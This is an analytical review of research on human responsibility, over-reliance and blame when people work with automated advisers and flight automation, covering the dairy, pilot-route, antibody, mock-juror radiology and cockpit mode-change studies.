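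His best policy is therefore to comply every time. If he does, the signal determines his actions, so H(X | Y) and his causal responsibility are both 0. The same is true of any operator whose every action follows a strict procedure based on automatic signals. Douer and colleagues compare such an operator to a physical device that turns signals into prescribed actions.

Five employees in different jobs then judged three written scenarios. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk while the shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier, was out of the room. The participant who worked as a control-room operator thought the operator in the scenario had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four, a shift supervisor, a quality manager, a chief financial officer and a production worker, held the operator fully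 or almost fully responsible.

In another scenario, an operator suspected an alert was false, went to check and found the container empty. Most of the five thought he had acted correctly, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still considered him responsible for the loss of 750 shekels. These three would have held him responsible whether he obeyed the alert or questioned it, which is very close to a double bind, although he had permission to do either.

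Some of the managers argued that the operator who ruined the milk should have called the supervisor. Douer and colleagues left this option out of their calculation, but based on the dairy's figures, including it probably would not have changed the result. If the operator called about every alert, and the calls caught every false one, he would save about 1.3 shekels per alert, less than the cost of a two-second delay. Calling seems obviously worthwhile only to someone who already knows that this alert was false.

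Douer and colleagues call the employees' statements anecdotal and compare the ratings to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character more than their circumstances. The comparison may be unfair to the managers. They were asked how responsible the operator was for the losses, and could have taken this to mean how answerable he was for them. A manager can believe that the alarm determined what the operator did and still think the operator has to answer for the losses, which would be unfair to the operator but would not be a mistake about causes.

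### Predicted, measured and perceived shares

The weapon and dairy calculations assume that people make the best use of the machine. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested what people actually do by having 60 students act as factory quality inspectors. The students saw rectangles of varying length and had to accept or reject each one, knowing that defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the item. One version of the light was right 69 percent of the time and the other 87 percent. The experimenters made the task harder for half the students by increasing the overlap in length between good and defective items.

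Each student judged 100 items with each light, using the first 50 to learn. They gained one point for a correct answer, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one. In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two accurate lights. One was so biased toward red that it flagged 80 percent of items, about half of them wrongly.

The table compares the share the model predicted for an ideal inspector, the share calculated from the students' choices, and the students' ratings of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

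| Students' task | Machine | Predicted | Measured | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate but biased toward red | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Douer and Meyer reported a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured shares across the six conditions. The model predicts when people will rely more on a machine, but the predicted and measured shares can still differ widely. For students with the hard task and an accurate, unbiased light, the model predicted a share of 12 percent, but the measured share was more than 40 percent in both experiments. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. These students would have done better to ignore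 the rectangles and obey the light, so taking a larger share of the decisions made their results worse.

The students' ratings rose and fell with their measured shares, and depended most on how good they thought the machine was. The ratings came from questions about how much they had used the light and whether they could have done as well without it, so they did not measure blame. Another question, closer to answerability, was whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, students with the hard task gave this an average of 5.9 with the less accurate light and 4.3 with the accurate one. They evidently thought a better machine reduced a person's responsibility but came nowhere near removing it.

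### When the score misleads

The physician can raise her share to 1 by ignoring the program and tossing a coin for every patient. Her choices are then independent of its recommendations, so the formula attributes the whole outcome to her, although choosing at random gives her no real control over her patients' health. A high score therefore does not show that a person is making informed decisions.

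Douer and Meyer's papers contain a partial reply. Their predicted shares assume a rational person who departs from the machine only when her own information justifies it, which excludes coin tossing. For real people, Douer and Meyer also calculate how well the person and machine together distinguish good items from bad. That calculation would show the coin tosser's poor performance, just as it showed that the overconfident students did worse than the light alone. But it is a separate measure, so the share is still not enough by itself.

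They present the share as a measure of "meaningful human control", assuming that such control requires some causal responsibility. If so, a low share is a warning sign, though a high share doesn't prove control. But even a low share can mislead. Suppose the physician works out every diagnosis herself before looking at the program's, and both are always right. Her share is 0 because the program's output is enough to predict her choices, yet she would have caught a mistake if there had been one. The share measures only what she adds to the program's contribution, so it doesn't count an ability to intervene that she never needs to use.

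The model assumes that the system's statistical behavior stays the same over time. This is a particular problem for Billings's case for the pilot's authority, which depends on failures that nobody foresaw. An analyst can include rare failures of known frequency, but she cannot assign probabilities to events that nobody has thought of. A pilot whose share of responsibility is close to zero on ordinary flights may still be the only one who can save the aircraft when an unforeseen failure occurs.

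### Judging a single accident

Both measures describe a design rather than an event, so the mismatch count is the same for a flight that crashes as for the thousands before it that landed safely. Douer and Meyer's share is an average over many cases, as are the accident probabilities that Inagaki and Sheridan used to compare braking systems. Douer and Meyer chose an average because designers have to decide before they know what will happen.

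Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with one by Chockler and Halpern, which assesses responsibility for a known outcome. A person's score is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made the person's action decisive. When the dairy operator flushed the full container, N was 0, because the milk would have survived if he had not pressed the button. He scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and 0 on Douer and Meyer's. Both scores are correct, because his policy of obeying every alert added nothing to what the sensors determined, but his pressing the button ruined this batch.

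An investigator can't learn from any of these numbers whether the operator knew that someone had just filled the container, whether he could safely have left the control room, or what would have happened to him if he had gone to check and been wrong. The investigator would need to know all of this to decide whether the operator was in a double bind.

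## Experiments with advice-giving machines

Several experimenters have studied machine advisers by giving many people the same problem and changing only the machine. This lets them test whether people choose better with a different machine, which an investigator cannot do after an accident. The results concern three effects that are easy to confuse. A person may lose control over a problem because the machine determines what she works on next. She may over-rely on advice by accepting a poor answer that she was free to reject. Other people may also blame her afterwards.

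Lack of authority, over-reliance on a machine's advice, and blame can each occur without the others. A technician can run every test a program specifies and still reject its conclusion. A pilot with full control of his route can accept a bad suggestion, and a jury can blame a doctor who used no machine. A double bind combines blame with a lack of authority, so an experimenter who finds only over-reliance has not found a double bind, although over-reliance may be how one begins.

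### When the program runs the diagnosis

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who diagnosed equipment faults with an expert system that directed the work. The account below follows the 1994 summary of the results by Woods and colleagues. As in Woods's hypothetical consultation, the program asks the questions and the technician supplies the data. If the technician reasons about the fault, he does so in parallel, outside the dialogue with the program.

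Woods and colleagues reported that this way of working was "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". These factors were novel situations, special conditions, errors in following the program's instructions, and bugs in the program. Suppose the program prompts the technician for a voltage and he measures it at the wrong terminal. The program then treats a healthy circuit as faulty and displays a series of questions about it. The questions make sense given the false reading, so the technician notices nothing odd unless he has his own idea of where the fault lies. Even then, he may need to go back and correct the reading, which the program may not allow.

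The example suggests why it should matter whether a technician takes an active or a passive part. A passive technician only fetches readings, so he has no independent view that would help him notice when the diagnosis has gone wrong. An active one can notice, but he has to test his own idea while also answering the program's questions, which do not help him test it. The 1994 summary does not compare the two roles, and it gives no number of technicians, no error rates and no comparison with technicians who ran the diagnosis themselves. Without that last comparison, a reader cannot tell how much of the brittleness came from the program's control and how much from its limited knowledge, which would have caused trouble no matter who ran the diagnosis.

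The experiment concerns technicians' loss of control over the problem. Woods and colleagues relied on argument for the other half of the double bind, the technician's responsibility. Nothing in their summary suggests that the experimenters varied whether technicians were held responsible for the result, so the study supports the claim about performance but only illustrates the claim about blame.

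### A suggestion that arrives early

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared different ways of dividing the work between pilot and computer. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, each spent about three hours, roughly half of it in training, with a computer that helped them reroute a flight around bad weather. The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs.

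In the sketching design, the pilot drew a route on a map by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes. In the constraints design, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The automatic design had both tools and also displayed a recommended route as soon as the case began. The experimenters varied how much the computer proposed and when, but every pilot could see the same weather data and made the final choice.

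Every pilot solved the same four cases. In three of them, a poor choice wasted little more than fuel and time. In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer recommended a bad route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft east through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. A route to the west was better. The constraints design led to the same eastern route if the pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, but to the western one if he accepted a little of each.

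| Number of pilots out of 10 who | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the computer's route close to the storm (Case 1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Took the more efficient northern route (Case 2) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Took the poor eastern route (Case 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out two or more kinds of route in detail (Case 3) | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The pilots who sketched routes never saw the computer's recommendations, so the two in the first row and the one in the third drew those routes themselves.

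The figures for Case 3 are the most striking, and Layton and colleagues ended their paper by citing the computer's ability "to induce 40% of the pilots studied" to choose a poor plan. But the groups were very small, and the paper gives no significance test for these figures. Five pilots in the sketching and automatic groups together took the eastern route. If the design had made no difference, chance alone would have put at least four of those five in the automatic group about 15 percent of the time. Taken alone, the result is weak evidence that the suggestion misled pilots.

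Case 1 provides better evidence, because the difference between the groups there would arise by chance less than 4 times in 1,000. It also shows how the effect works. All thirty pilots flew north of a line of storms. Partway along, each pilot had to choose whether to stay north or turn toward his destination on a leg that ran close to the forecast storm. The sketching pilots had to plan that leg themselves, so they enlarged the map, saw how near the storm was, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of them kept farther away. Most of the others viewed the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the weather comfortably. Both routes were reasonable in this case, so the extra caution was not yet an advantage.

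### Why "over-reliance" explains so little

In Case 3, the pilots in the automatic group ended up with the poor route more often than the sketching pilots, even though they checked more. Nine of the ten who began with a suggestion worked out at least two kinds of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots (last row of the table). This supports the view of Layton and colleagues that labels such as "lazy" or "too trusting" are too shallow.

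One of them, for example, compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan before looking at any weather, then sketched a route to the west. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet along the last third of the western route. He rejected it for that single fault and, with no other plan ready, took the computer's route without asking what the storms beside it might do. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

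Pilots could make the same mistake unaided. One sketching pilot chose each leg by looking only at the weather nearby, and drew the poor eastern route. He too preferred the western route afterwards. Another sketching pilot went around the storms to the east and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. In Case 2, four pilots in the sketching group also chose a worse route, a southern one that needed about 3 percent more fuel and 8 more minutes. Three of them had not looked at the winds. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple advice to avoid automation so that people stay involved.

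Whoever answers for an outcome needs effective authority, and designers can take away some of that authority just by presenting an answer before the person has studied the question. The pilots had the formal right to reject the suggested route, the tools to draw another, and the training to judge the weather. Even so, seeing a finished route made some of them less likely to look at the information that would have given them a reason to reject it. In the model of overriding, their ability to tell good advice from bad fell when they needed it, and it took no penalty to make them more likely to accept the advice.

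Removing the computer's suggestion would return that authority to the pilot, but the experiment showed that it can also waste fuel. Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer instead offer the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose between them. They admitted that pilots might fixate on these options and miss a better one. They also proposed an alert for routes that pass too close to a developing storm. They tested neither proposal in this experiment.

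Participants had the same responsibility under every design. One pilot said in praise of the system, "It's like delegating responsibility." He probably meant that the computer relieved him of some work, since on a real flight he would still have had to answer for the route. In the experiment he was not accountable for anything, because there were no actual passengers or storm. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. That experiment also varied the computer's suggestions but not the participants' responsibility.

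### Letting the person go first

If a ready-made answer keeps people from studying the problem, a machine that critiques their answer after they give it should do better. Miller suggested that critiquing would have advantages but did not compare it with other designs. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports such a comparison. The study is older than its citation date, which is the year the publisher put it online.

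The participants, 32 certified medical technologists, had to identify antibodies in a patient's blood. This is part of finding blood that is safe to transfuse, since some antibodies attack donated red cells. The technologist has to rule out possible antibodies one by one from a set of test reactions, so an early mistake can lead to a wrong conclusion. One version of the computer completed parts of this analysis on request. The other monitored the technologist's analysis and critiqued it along the way.

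Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the version that completed subtasks than with the critiquing version. The abstract describes the work as a pilot study and gives neither the number of errors nor a significance test, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The difference is in the direction one would expect from the flight-planning experiment, although the task and profession were different.

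The technologists using the first version decided when to hand over a subtask, instead of having the machine run the whole consultation, and they could presumably have done every step themselves. The extra errors therefore suggest over-reliance more than loss of control. Technologists who delegated a step may not have become familiar enough with the data to judge the result, much as happened to the pilots who looked at a finished route.

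The comparison does not show whether a critic is better than no machine. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested this in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* by comparing technologists who used a critiquing system with technologists who had no decision support. The group with the critic had a lower rate of misdiagnosis across four cases, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 5 in a million. This is far stronger statistical evidence than the pilot study offers. Together, the two studies suggest that a good critic can improve this kind of work, and may improve it more than a machine that does part of the work on request.

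Both experiments test only the part of Woods's remedy that concerns performance. The error rates don't show how a technologist who disregarded a criticism would fare after a patient was harmed, because nobody in the experiments judged technologists in that situation.

### What mock jurors thought of the radiologist

Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied that kind of judgment directly in an experiment published in *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that they asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice suits. The radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and an abnormality in a patient's chest in the other.

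The experimenters randomly varied what the jurors were told about artificial intelligence. Some heard nothing about it. Others were told that an AI system had also examined the scan and had either found the abnormality or missed it. Some of this second group were also told how often the system was wrong. For a system that misses an abnormality, the relevant figure is the false omission rate, the proportion of its "normal" results that are wrong. The table gives the results for the brain bleed.

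| What jurors learned about the AI system | Share who sided with the patient's side |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | About 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and has a stated false omission rate | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's mistake and the patient's outcome were the same in every row, so outcome bias cannot explain the differences between rows. The jurors evidently judged a radiologist who had departed from correct advice more harshly than one who had shared the machine's mistake. This completes the explanation of why physicians might stop overriding a program.

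These verdicts don't show that the jurors were irrational. If an AI system found the bleed, the bleed was probably visible on the scan, and the system had specifically warned the radiologist about it. Both facts are relevant to whether he took reasonable care. If the system also missed the bleed, it may have been hard to see. Bernstein suggests instead that people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. That may be so, but the fall from half to a third occurred when the radiologist agreed with the system. A low false omission rate could have helped him for the opposite reason, by persuading jurors that the system's normal results are nearly always right and that anyone might have relied on them.

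These results give some support to the claim that people are faulted whichever way they choose. About half the jurors voted against the radiologist when he went along with the machine, and about three quarters did when he did not. But the experiment did not include a case where someone rightly rejects the advice and then fails to find the correct answer, or one where the radiologist acts on a false alarm and the patient has a needless operation.

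That last omission limits what readers can infer from the figures about a radiologist's incentives. When the system flagged a bleed, Bernstein and colleagues measured the penalty for dismissing a correct flag, but not for acting on a false one. When the system reported a normal scan, they measured the penalty for accepting a wrong result, but not for pursuing a bleed that was not there. A radiologist needs to know the penalties for both errors in the same decision to work out when overriding the system is safer for her.

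Suppose jurors would blame a radiologist for a false alarm only 5 percent of the time (an invented figure), and that all the lawsuits are equally likely and equally costly. Overriding is worthwhile when p exceeds O/(O + F), so she should dismiss a flag only if she is more than 0.75/(0.75 + 0.05), or about 94 percent, sure that it is wrong. When the system reports a normal scan, she should override it if she thinks there is more than a 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 percent, chance that it is wrong. Patients would have more follow-up tests, and some would need them. Woods predicted that fear of penalties could make users stop overriding altogether, but here it would make them more willing to override normal results, though not flags.

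### A second look at the scan

Bernstein and other members of the team returned to the brain-bleed case in a follow-up published in March 2026. A preprint of that work, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes 282 participants who read about the case. To test whether the radiologist's own behavior affects how liable he seems, the experimenters varied whether he had reviewed the scan once or twice.

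Nearly 75 percent of the mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he reviewed the scan once, compared with 53 percent when he reviewed it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The single-review figure is very close to the earlier one for a radiologist who disagreed with a correct AI system, and Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms that the case was the same. The follow-up is therefore some evidence that the earlier figure was not due to chance, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence, since the same research group obtained both results.

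The second review changed how the radiologist had worked without changing the mistake or the harm. This suggests that jurors consider the quality of a decision process and not just the result. A second review also gives hospitals a partial defense against the double bind, but it takes up time that the AI system was supposed to save, and slightly more than half of the jurors still found against the radiologist. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reviewing twice would help when the system has missed the abnormality too.

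Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, thinks the incentives already discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. He told Radiology Business, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The verdicts make his warning plausible by showing that radiologists would have a reason to defer to an alarm. But they come from members of the public considering a hypothetical case, and finding out whether radiologists do defer for that reason would require studying radiologists.

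Mock verdicts are also an imperfect guide to real ones. A real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides and deliberates before it decides, and many disputes never reach a jury. A defense lawyer could bring out the system's false alarms, which might reduce the penalty for disagreeing with it. These differences make the exact percentages uncertain, but they cast less doubt on the order of the results, since a plaintiff's lawyer would presumably emphasize a flag that the radiologist had dismissed.

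### Who answered for the result

None of these experimenters held some practitioners responsible for a result but not others. Those who studied technicians, pilots and technologists either assumed that the practitioners were responsible or left responsibility out, and those who studied jurors measured it through the jurors' verdicts on a fictional person.

| Experiment | What it examined | Effect it bears on | Place of responsibility |
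|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Diagnosis directed by a program | Loss of control | Assumed |
| Layton and colleagues | Source and timing of a suggested route | Over-reliance | Not varied |
| Guerlain and colleagues, both studies | Criticism compared with completed subtasks, or with no machine | Over-reliance, errors | Not varied |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2025 | AI result and its error rate | Blame | Measured as a verdict |
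| Bernstein and colleagues, 2026 | One or two reviews of the scan | Blame | Measured as a verdict |

Douer and Meyer's students came a little closer to being accountable for their choices, since they lost points for passing a defective item. But every student faced the same penalties, so the effect of different penalties remains unknown.

A direct test would give practitioners the same program and the same cases, but vary the penalties for their mistakes. Half might lose much more pay for wrongly overriding the program than for wrongly following it, while the other half would lose the same amount for either mistake. Within each half, some participants would have the means to check the advice, such as extra data and enough time, and others would not. If penalties alone keep people from overriding, the unequal penalties should reduce correct overrides even among participants who can check the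 advice. If the main problem is that people cannot check the advice well, equal penalties should do little to improve the decisions of participants who lack the means to check. Losing pay is much milder than facing a lawsuit, so a weak effect in the laboratory would not rule out a strong one in a hospital.

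## Pilot surveys and simulator studies of unexpected mode changes

Penalties can influence only someone who knows there is a choice to make. A radiologist knows when a program has flagged a scan, but a pilot may not realize she has a decision to make, because an airliner's automation can change how it flies the aircraft without her direct command.

A mode is a setting that determines how the automation behaves and what a given input does. In altitude-hold mode the autopilot keeps the aircraft level, whereas in vertical-speed mode it makes the aircraft climb or descend at a rate the pilot has chosen. Nadine Sarter, a researcher at Ohio State University, worked with Woods on how pilots keep track of modes. Their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) describes several ways a mode can change without the pilot asking for it.

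### How modes change

The simplest mode change happens when the aircraft reaches a target. If a pilot tells the automation to climb to 10,000 feet, it levels off there and switches to altitude-hold mode. When a controller then clears her to 14,000 feet, she has to both dial in the new altitude and engage a climb mode again.

The automation also changes mode to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects a rate of climb so high that the aircraft starts to lose too much airspeed, the automation reverts to "level change" mode. This mode keeps the airspeed safe, but the rate of climb can change sharply without further input from the pilot.

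An input can also have an unexpected effect because of the mode the automation is already in. Sarter and Woods illustrated this with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. During the approach, the aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude the crew had selected earlier, and the automation began to capture it. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Usually he would also have had to pull a knob to start this kind of descent, but during a capture, selecting a lower altitude was enough to put the aircraft into "open descent" mode.

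In open descent, the automation sets the engines to idle and controls the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. It also ignores any altitude limits that the crew has programmed. The effect on the flight path follows from the balance of forces. At a steady speed,

sin γ = (T − D)/W,

where γ is the angle of the flight path, T the thrust, D the drag and W the weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drag is a tenth of the weight and the aircraft is flying at 140 knots. A normal approach at 3 degrees needs thrust of about 5 percent of the weight, and the aircraft descends at about 740 feet per minute. With the engines at idle, which is close to no thrust, it has to descend at nearly 6 degrees, or about 1,400 feet per minute, to keep its speed. The pilot has chosen an altitude and a speed, and the mode has turned them into a descent almost twice as steep.

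About 10 seconds before impact, the crew at Bangalore discovered what had happened, but with the engines at idle it was too late to recover. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not know he was within 200 feet of the earlier altitude, so he neither expected a mode change nor watched for one. This is plausible, but it is a reconstruction of what he was thinking.

### A hidden transfer of authority

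One can read such a change as an unannounced transfer of authority. The pilot had been deciding how the aircraft would descend, and now a mode she did not choose determines it. She is still responsible for the flight but, like the captain whose autopilot masked the ice on the wings, she has no reason to step in until she notices.

Sarter and Woods came close to this reading. They thought pilots must be able to answer questions such as "Who is in charge?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, added that automation surprises result when machines gain autonomy and authority without becoming easier to observe. However, they explained the problem as a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine. A further interpretation combines their findings with Billings's requirement that pilots be informed, and claims that a mode change moves effective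 authority to the machine but leaves responsibility with the pilot.

In *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems*, NASA researcher Rudisill reported that some pilots were uncomfortable being responsible for a flight while handing control to a "silent and powerful controller". She was describing monitoring automation in general, not mode changes.

The interpretation does not fit every mode change. A pilot who asked the automation to level off at 10,000 feet has lost nothing when it does so, even if she doesn't notice. Billings allowed a machine to take command in situations defined in advance, and levelling off at a chosen altitude is one of them. The interpretation fits better when the pilot would have objected to the change had she known about it, as the crew at Bangalore surely would have.

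An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do what was expected. It usually comes some time after the misunderstanding that caused it. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays of the automation's status. By then, the pilot may have little time left to respond.

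According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Only the first condition concerns who decides, and the others concern knowledge and display design, which suggests that loss of authority is at most part of the explanation.

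### What pilots reported

Earl Wiener found in the 1980s that about 55 percent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods wanted to know what the surprises were, so they sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe actual incidents. They received 135 replies.

The replies contained 28 reports of uncommanded mode changes, most of them about the reversion from vertical speed to level change. There were more reports about the modes that manage the vertical path (63) and about entering data (54). Many of the data-entry problems arose because three slightly different versions of the software were in use, and each required a different entry format. When the computer rejected an entry, the pilot could see that something was wrong.

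Six reports described a more direct loss of control. In one, the aircraft had captured the radio beams that guide it down to the runway when a controller told the crew to stay at their present altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The pilots selected altitude hold and then a new heading, but neither mode would engage while approach mode was active. They finally switched the whole system off. They knew the automation was not doing what they wanted, so the problem was poor directability more than poor awareness.

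These figures do not show how often surprises happen. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a memorable incident to report may have been more likely to respond. Self-reports can also miss hidden transfers of authority, because a pilot cannot report a mode change she never noticed.

Sarter and Woods later collected reports of surprises from Airbus A320 pilots and watched crews fly full simulated missions. Woods and Sarter's 1998 paper draws on this work. The simulations exposed a variety of breakdowns between crews and automation. The same breakdowns occurred occasionally on ordinary flights, mostly without significant consequences, though a few contributed to near misses and accidents. Pilots' skill usually made up for the difficulties. One pilot complained that changes could always sneak in "unless you stare at it".

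More recently, De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that a pilot experiences about three surprises a year in ordinary flying. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analyzed 180 events that the pilots described. In 90 percent of them the aircraft never entered an undesired state, and only one led to damage. If a pilot has three surprises a year and a tenth of them involve an undesired state, each pilot would experience roughly one such event every three years. An airline that employs thousands of pilots would therefore see them regularly.

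De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare two explanations. The first is that pilots come to trust the automation too much and stop checking it. The second is that they keep a reasonable picture of the situation until something no longer fits, and then revise it. The responses fit the second explanation better. Of the 176 pilots who said how the surprise came to light, 89 percent had noticed it themselves, 7 percent learned of it from an alerting system, and 5 percent from a fellow pilot. In 59 percent of the events, the pilot's trust in the automation did not change afterwards.

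The result on causes is less convincing. Pilots could name several causes for each event, and in 63 percent of events they named a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that certified aircraft systems seldom fail, so they concluded that the pilot had misunderstood a system that was working normally. They may often be right, but they had no independent record of what the aircraft had done.

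They also reported that too much trust was a minor cause, at 12 percent, compared with 19 percent for lack of knowledge. But the 12 percent is a share of all 315 causes named, while the 19 percent appears to be a share of the 180 events. Pilots named too much trust 38 times, which is 21 percent of the events, so on the same basis it was about as common as lack of knowledge.

One pilot described an aircraft that turned back toward the start of the approach after the crew had programmed a new one. He said the reason was clear, but he was still surprised for a fraction of a second. The survey's count includes this kind of surprise, although it involves neither a gap in knowledge nor a lasting loss of authority.

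### What pilots knew when researchers asked

Pilots may not think to mention some situations in self-reports, so Sarter and Woods put them in such situations. They first watched 10 crews learning to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered routine tasks but had trouble keeping track of uncommanded mode changes, even late in their training. Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft, and six were about to finish their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control.

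Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle drives the thrust levers to takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. It then changes mode, and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. At 40 knots, the pilot must disconnect the autothrottle first, or the levers will move forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one did so because he believed it was standard procedure; he did not know what would happen otherwise.

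Authority shifts here without a command from the pilot. The same hand movement stops the aircraft's acceleration at 70 knots but may fail to do so at 40. The pilots were answering a question before the takeoff, however. If they had actually been stopping an aircraft, they might have felt the levers move and held them back, as some said they would. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not understand the autothrottle would anticipate the need to hold them back.

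Other answers bear on the changes that pilots had reported in the survey:

| What the pilots had to know or do | Result |
|---|---|
| Say what happens if the selected vertical speed is too high | 5 of the 14 experienced pilots and all 6 trainees could not |
| Say at what altitude go-around mode becomes available during a landing | 5 of 20 could |
| Get out of approach mode after it has captured the beams | 7 of 20 knew no way, and 7 more named at least one way that would not work |

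The simulator also cut off the signal that guides the aircraft's descent. Its indications vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. After the flight, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Unlike a survey, a simulator lets researchers put every pilot in the same rare situation and check their answers against what the automation does. Simulator studies cannot measure how often the situation arises in service. Sarter and Woods chose events that previous pilots had found difficult, so the failure rates apply to hard cases. The pilots did not face an inquiry afterwards, so the study tested awareness and control but not responsibility.

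### Where pilots looked

Researchers at Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois later recorded pilots' eye movements to find out why they missed mode changes. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described the setup when the analysis had just begun. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew an hour-long trip in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with an experimenter as the second pilot. Three times, the experimenters artificially changed a mode indication to see whether the pilot would notice.

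Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published what appears to be the same study in 2007. The pilots watched basic flight parameters much more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they did not work out what an indication meant for the aircraft's behavior.

The study gives direct evidence, without relying on pilots' memories, that an experienced pilot can fail to notice a transfer of control. The artificial changes are harder to interpret. If an indication changes but the aircraft flies on as before, a pilot watching speed and altitude sees nothing wrong, and giving those priority may be sensible. It works less well when a real mode change affects the flight path only some time later. An experimenter also sat in the other seat, in place of a colleague who might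 have spotted the change, although the Dutch survey suggests that colleagues seldom do.

### Nagoya

In the 1994 Nagoya accident, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was on a normal approach when the crew inadvertently activated go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew and the autopilot then made opposing control inputs until the aircraft stalled. Someone had operated the control that engaged the mode, so the change was not strictly uncommanded, but it altered what the crew's next inputs would do without anyone intending it.

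In Rudisill's account, the crew tried to return to the approach path by pushing the control column forward. The column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the tail that raise or lower the nose. Meanwhile, the automation tilted the whole horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached, to bring the nose up. Opposing inputs like these can partly cancel for a time, so the aircraft seems only sluggish while it becomes badly out of balance. The stabilizer reached its full nose-up setting, the automation's input eventually overcame the crew's, and the aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed.

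Pushing hard on the column normally disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode below a certain altitude it did not, because the designers had removed this method as a protection. The crew had to use another control to disconnect it. Rudisill thinks they may have believed they had disconnected the autopilot and were flying by hand.

She writes that the crew should either have let the automation fly the go-around or have disconnected it completely. Either would probably have worked, but both required knowing that the autopilot was still flying. The crew had full formal authority over the aircraft but had clearly lost effective authority, because the action a pilot would normally use to take control had stopped working.

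It is doubtful that this was also a double bind. Going around is routine, and the crew would hardly have faced blame for letting the aircraft climb and trying the approach again. They could have escaped without penalty if they had understood their situation. But like practitioners in a double bind, they are judged afterwards by reviewers who know about the mode and ask why the crew did not simply switch it off. Woods and Sarter report that designers confronted with such breakdowns often replied that the system had "performed as designed". They also quote a 1997 presentation about Airbus that blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of "trouble free" aircraft.

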